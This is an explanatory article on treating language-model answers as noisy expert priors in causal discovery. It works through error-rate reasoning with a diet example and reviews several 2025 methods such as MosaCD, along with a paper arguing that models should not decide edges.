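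Repeating a question may not be enough to reveal that a model has no belief about the answer. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, asked two models how alcohol content is distributed, given that it affects both the density and quality of wine. GPT-3.5 gave a mean of 12.5 and GPT-4o a mean of 10.5, both plausible percentages for wine. When the question made alcohol a common cause of "cat" and "mouse", both models gave a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the usual default in statistics. A model could give that default every time, and it would look like a settled belief unless it was compared with the answer about wine.

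### From "unknown" to starting again

The mildest response is to let the model leave the direction of an arrow undecided, since a forced choice produces a direction even when the model has no basis for one. Verma and colleagues offered the edge types of a partial ancestral graph, which can leave the end of an arrow undetermined or mark a hidden common cause. They scored the results by structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph would give the wrong effect of an intervention. On the Asia graph, the distance fell from 6.4 with ordinary pair questions and voting to 3.8 with the wider choice of edges. A graph that leaves directions open normally gets a range of scores, but here both ends of the range were the same, so the improvement seems to have come more from better choices of arrow than from leaving directions open.

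If the model gives definite answers but they conflict, the auditor can keep the arrow, mark it as disputed, and include the counts for each wording. Whoever uses the graph can then calculate the result with and without that arrow. In the original invented town, for instance, dropping exercise → diet would raise the estimated effect of diet from 30 points to 48.

When data are available, a more cautious response is to give the model's answer limited weight alongside the data. If a statistical method is more reliable than the model on a certain kind of question, the auditor can use that method's answer instead.

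As a last resort, the auditor can discard the answers. This is reasonable when the model does no better than chance on similar questions with known answers, or when it treats nonsense variables like real ones. The auditor should then discard all of the answers, because keeping only the plausible ones would produce a causal graph that reflects the auditor's beliefs rather than the model's.

### The same trial with two error rates

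The weight an answer deserves depends on how often similar answers are wrong. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that the good diet raises the share of people who lose weight by 30 percentage points or that it has no effect. The model's answer is that the diet has no effect. If the model is wrong on 30% of similar questions with known answers, the odds are now 7 to 3 in favour of no effect.

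A trial then puts 20 people on the good diet and 20 on the bad one. In the first group 13 lose weight, and in the second 7 do. These are exactly the 65% and 35% we would expect if the diet works. If it doesn't, we would expect 50% in both groups. For 26 of the 40 people, the outcome was the likelier one under the first claim, so the result is

(0.65²⁶ × 0.35¹⁴) / 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 6.2

times as likely if the diet works. Dividing 7/3 by 6.2 gives odds of 0.375, so the probability that diet has no effect falls from 70% to 27%. The trial has overturned the model's answer.

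If the auditor had asked the model five times, got the same answer each time, and treated the answers as independent evidence, the odds in favor of no effect would be (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. This is equivalent to assuming an error rate of 1.4%. After the same trial, the auditor would still put the probability of no effect at 92%. A second trial with the same result would lower it to 64%, and only a third would bring it below half, to 22%.

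Multiplying the odds would have been right if the model's errors were independent across calls. Here the model repeated the same error, so the last four answers added no information. In general, an answer with error rate ε multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε. At an error rate of 50%, this factor is 1, so the answer doesn't change the odds.

### Where the error rate comes from

The simplest assumption is that the model has the same error rate on every question. Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) assumed this, and that errors are independent of each other, in *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, an early attempt to combine a model's answers with data. Their method starts with all the graphs that fit the independences in the data, gives each the same probability, and updates these probabilities using the model's answers about causal direction.

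Suppose that in another town, exercise and weight loss are independent once we know a person's diet. Three graphs fit: exercise → diet → weight loss, the reversed chain, and a fork in which diet causes both. If the model answers that exercise affects diet and diet affects weight loss, and we assume an error rate of 30%, the three graphs have probabilities of 62%, 11% and 27%, respectively. The program draws arrows only while the risk of excluding the true graph stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, it would draw diet → weight loss, which the first chain and the fork share, and leave the link between exercise and diet undirected. If we assumed an error rate of 5% instead, the first chain would have a probability of 95%, and the program would draw both arrows.

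Long and colleagues tested this on four published networks, starting from the correct set of graphs for each. With simulated experts that erred at a fixed rate, the true graph stayed in the set as often as the chosen limit required. With two versions of GPT-3.5, the final graphs were generally closer to the truth than the starting set. But the newer version was often overconfident, so the program underestimated the risk and drew wrong arrows even when the limit was strict. On the Alarm network, the program eliminated the true graph even at strict limits, which Long and colleagues attribute to ambiguous variable descriptions.

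A single rate is also unrealistic because a model may be much more accurate on some subjects than others. In *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) assume that the description of a question helps predict whether the model will answer it correctly. They took pairs of variables with a known cause, such as the age and height of abalones, and kept those on which the language model and a statistical method gave different answers. They then trained a classifier to predict from the description which of the two was right. For a new pair, the classifier chooses which answer to use.

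The table shows accuracy on 52 test pairs. Alone, GPT-4o was right 75.1% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 75.5%.

| Statistical method | Alone | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 44.2% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| RECI | 65.4% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| bQCD | 69.2% | 79.5% | 82.0% |

The largest gain over the language model alone was only three or four pairs, and there was no gain with LiNGAM and GPT-4o. The classifier had only 11 to 36 disagreements to learn from. The language models were right more than half the time in every subject, so distrusting them completely was not justified in any subject. The method did far better with a simulated expert that was right 95% of the time in biology, economics and physics and 5% of the time in climate and medicine. That expert scored 53.5% alone and 87.3% combined with RECI. Deferral is therefore most useful when a model's weaknesses are large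 and confined to certain subjects, but finding them requires questions with known answers in each subject.

### Counting answers as data arrive

Verma and colleagues treat each answer as a random draw from the model's distribution over edge types. Their data arrive in batches, and a statistical algorithm produces a graph for each batch. A program then queries the model about selected links and adds its answers to a running tally. Once an edge type's tally passes a threshold, the program treats that edge as background knowledge for later batches.

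On Asia, the method had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the next best method. On Child, it scored 0.43, against 0.37 for the best method that used only data. On Alarm, it again had the best F1 (0.29), but a method that used only data was closer to the true graph by a modified Hamming distance (45.0 against 50.9).

A tally of repeated draws measures random variation, and a stable error will fill it with the same wrong edge. The printed threshold makes this worse. It is

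α × E × T + (1 − α) × √(T × (1 − T/N)),

where T is the number of answers about this link, N the number about all links, E the entropy of the answers (0 when they all agree) and α a weight between 0 and 1. After a single answer, T is 1 and E is 0, so the threshold is below 1. Taken literally, the rule accepts an edge the first time the model names it.

Agreement among the tallied answers is also weak evidence of accuracy. On one set of website data, the average entropy fell from 0.31 in the first batch to 0.00 in the sixth and seventh, which Verma and colleagues interpret as decreasing uncertainty, but the final graph had an F1 of only 0.20. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the reference graph, which was produced by another algorithm. However, the entropy may have fallen only because the prompts included more and more of the graph built so far, which could have led the model to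 stay consistent with its earlier answers.

Their estimates of causal strength recovered better from a bad prior. In the wine data, where alcohol content averages about 11, starting from a prior with a mean of 50 slowed convergence, but the estimates still approached the values they would have had if alcohol content had been observed. Later data could correct that prior, whereas an edge accepted as background knowledge constrains how the algorithm uses later data.

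### Keeping one error from spreading

One wrong arrow can lead to others. If exercise and weight loss are independent given diet, choosing exercise → diet also forces diet → weight loss, because diet would otherwise be a collider. In a long chain, one wrong direction can reverse every arrow after it. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (Lyu, Turcan and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the first arrows more reliable and to follow the safer inferences first.

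MosaCD uses independence tests to decide which variables are linked. It then asks a language model for the direction of each link, repeating the question with the two options in both orders. It keeps an arrow only if the majority answer is the same in both orders, and drops any arrow that would create a cycle or contradict the recorded independences. MosaCD doesn't need a numerical error rate, but it assumes that unreliable answers will usually change with the order of the options or conflict with the data. It therefore misses errors that stay the same in both orders and fit the data.

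The second improvement is that MosaCD looks for new colliders later than PC does. PC starts with colliders, and it infers one when the middle variable is missing from the set that made the outer two independent. Suppose there are ten variables, with diet as the middle variable between exercise and weight loss, and PC tests whether those two are independent given sets of two others. Of the 28 possible sets, 7 include diet and 21 don't. If each test is equally likely to find a false independence, three quarters of these mistakes will involve sets without diet and so suggest that diet is a collider. MosaCD therefore starts from the model's arrows and uses evidence that variables are not colliders before it looks for new colliders. The formal analysis assumes that test errors are independent and that all short paths between the outer variables pass through the middle one. The second assumption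 held for 71% of the relevant cases in the benchmarks.

With GPT-4o-mini, an average of 5.0% of MosaCD's first arrows were wrong, compared with 27.1% of those that PC took from colliders. Among the methods that used language models, MosaCD had the best or joint best F1 on 9 of 13 benchmarks. Its average F1 was 0.76, and the next best was 0.66, for the causal-order method of Vashishtha and colleagues. When Lyu and colleagues replaced variable descriptions in an insurance network with uninformative ones, the model supplied fewer correct arrows but still few wrong ones, because the filter mostly produced abstentions where the model didn't know the answer.

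### Should a model decide anything?

All these methods let a model's answers influence the final graph. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answers should never do so, even as priors with limited weight. On their view, a model may help an algorithm search, for instance by suggesting which changes to a graph to try next, but only statistical tests or scores should determine whether an arrow exists and which way it points.

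Their theoretical argument starts from how language models assign probabilities to text. The probability of each word depends on all the words before it:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

In a causal graph, each variable depends only on its direct causes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. When a language model predicts how people walk, it uses the word for rain, although rain is irrelevant once we know that the ground is wet. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

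This argument fails because the word-by-word formula is true of any text, including text written by an epidemiologist. A model that had learned the independence could process the word for rain and give it no weight. Word order also doesn't limit the causal claims a sentence can express.

The experiments are better evidence. Wu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sentences that connected a cause and an effect either explicitly ("because", "therefore") or less directly ("trigger", "pave the way for"). They wrote each text twice, once with the cause first and once with the effect first. Some models did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially with the less direct wordings. Irrelevant material did little harm before or after the causal statement, but a lot between the cause and the effect. Precision and recall both declined as this gap grew to as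 many as 150 words or ten other entities.

In another test, the models had to find dependences among three variables in 100 rows of numbers. They did slightly better with one or two significant digits, and fell to about chance as the number of digits rose.

The experiments with sentences tested how well models from 2024 or earlier read causal claims in a prompt, so they are limited evidence about stored beliefs. They are a good reason to vary the wording of questions, and the experiment with numbers is a good reason to leave calculation to statistical software. None of these experiments shows that a model's answers contain no useful information about causes.

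Wu and colleagues also object to priors. They argue that when methods add a term for the model's opinion to a score for how well the graph fits the data, the two terms are on different scales. But by Bayes' rule, the logarithm of a graph's probability given the data is the logarithm of its fit plus the logarithm of its prior, up to a constant, so adding the terms is correct if the prior is a realistic probability. The objection applies to priors with an arbitrary weight, which have the same effect as an error rate set too low. In Wu and colleagues' test on 14 networks, GPT-4 received background text from sources such as Wikipedia, and most of its wrong claims remained after they were combined with data.

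Even in the role they permit, the model's answers can still determine the result. Their search begins by removing pairs of variables that the model rates as very unlikely to be causally related, which rules out an arrow between them unless the search later restores the pair. The standard scores they use, BIC and BDeu, also don't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences, such as a chain and its reverse, so the result may depend on where the search started and which changes the model suggested. The model's output would then have determined the direction of the arrows, and there would be no record of this.

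MosaCD does let the model determine directions. With the same propagation rules, adding the model raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.90 on Child and from 0.67 to 0.87 on the insurance network. These results are good evidence against banning the practice completely, at least for subjects that people have written about. Wu and colleagues are right that prompts containing the answer can inflate results like these, and that the purpose of causal discovery is to find relations nobody knows yet. Lyu and colleagues reworded the variable names and included three datasets published after the model's training cutoff, but they could not rule out memorisation entirely. Excluding the model's opinion would be much easier to defend for relations that few papers discuss.

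### The corrected graph and the elicited one

Correcting a model's answers with data can improve the graph, but the corrected graph no longer describes the model's beliefs. In the worked example, the model answered five times that diet has no effect, yet with the correct error rate the combined graph would probably contain an arrow from diet to weight loss. Anyone who used that graph to predict the model's dietary advice could easily be wrong.

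A model's answers can also partly reflect the data before any correction. MosaCD's prompts include results from the independence tests, and Verma and colleagues' prompts include parts of the graph built from earlier batches. An auditor who wants to know what a model believes should therefore elicit and store its answers before showing it any data, and publish the corrected graph separately. If the model answers that diet has no effect under every wording of the question, the graph of its stored answers should have no arrow there, whatever the trials found.
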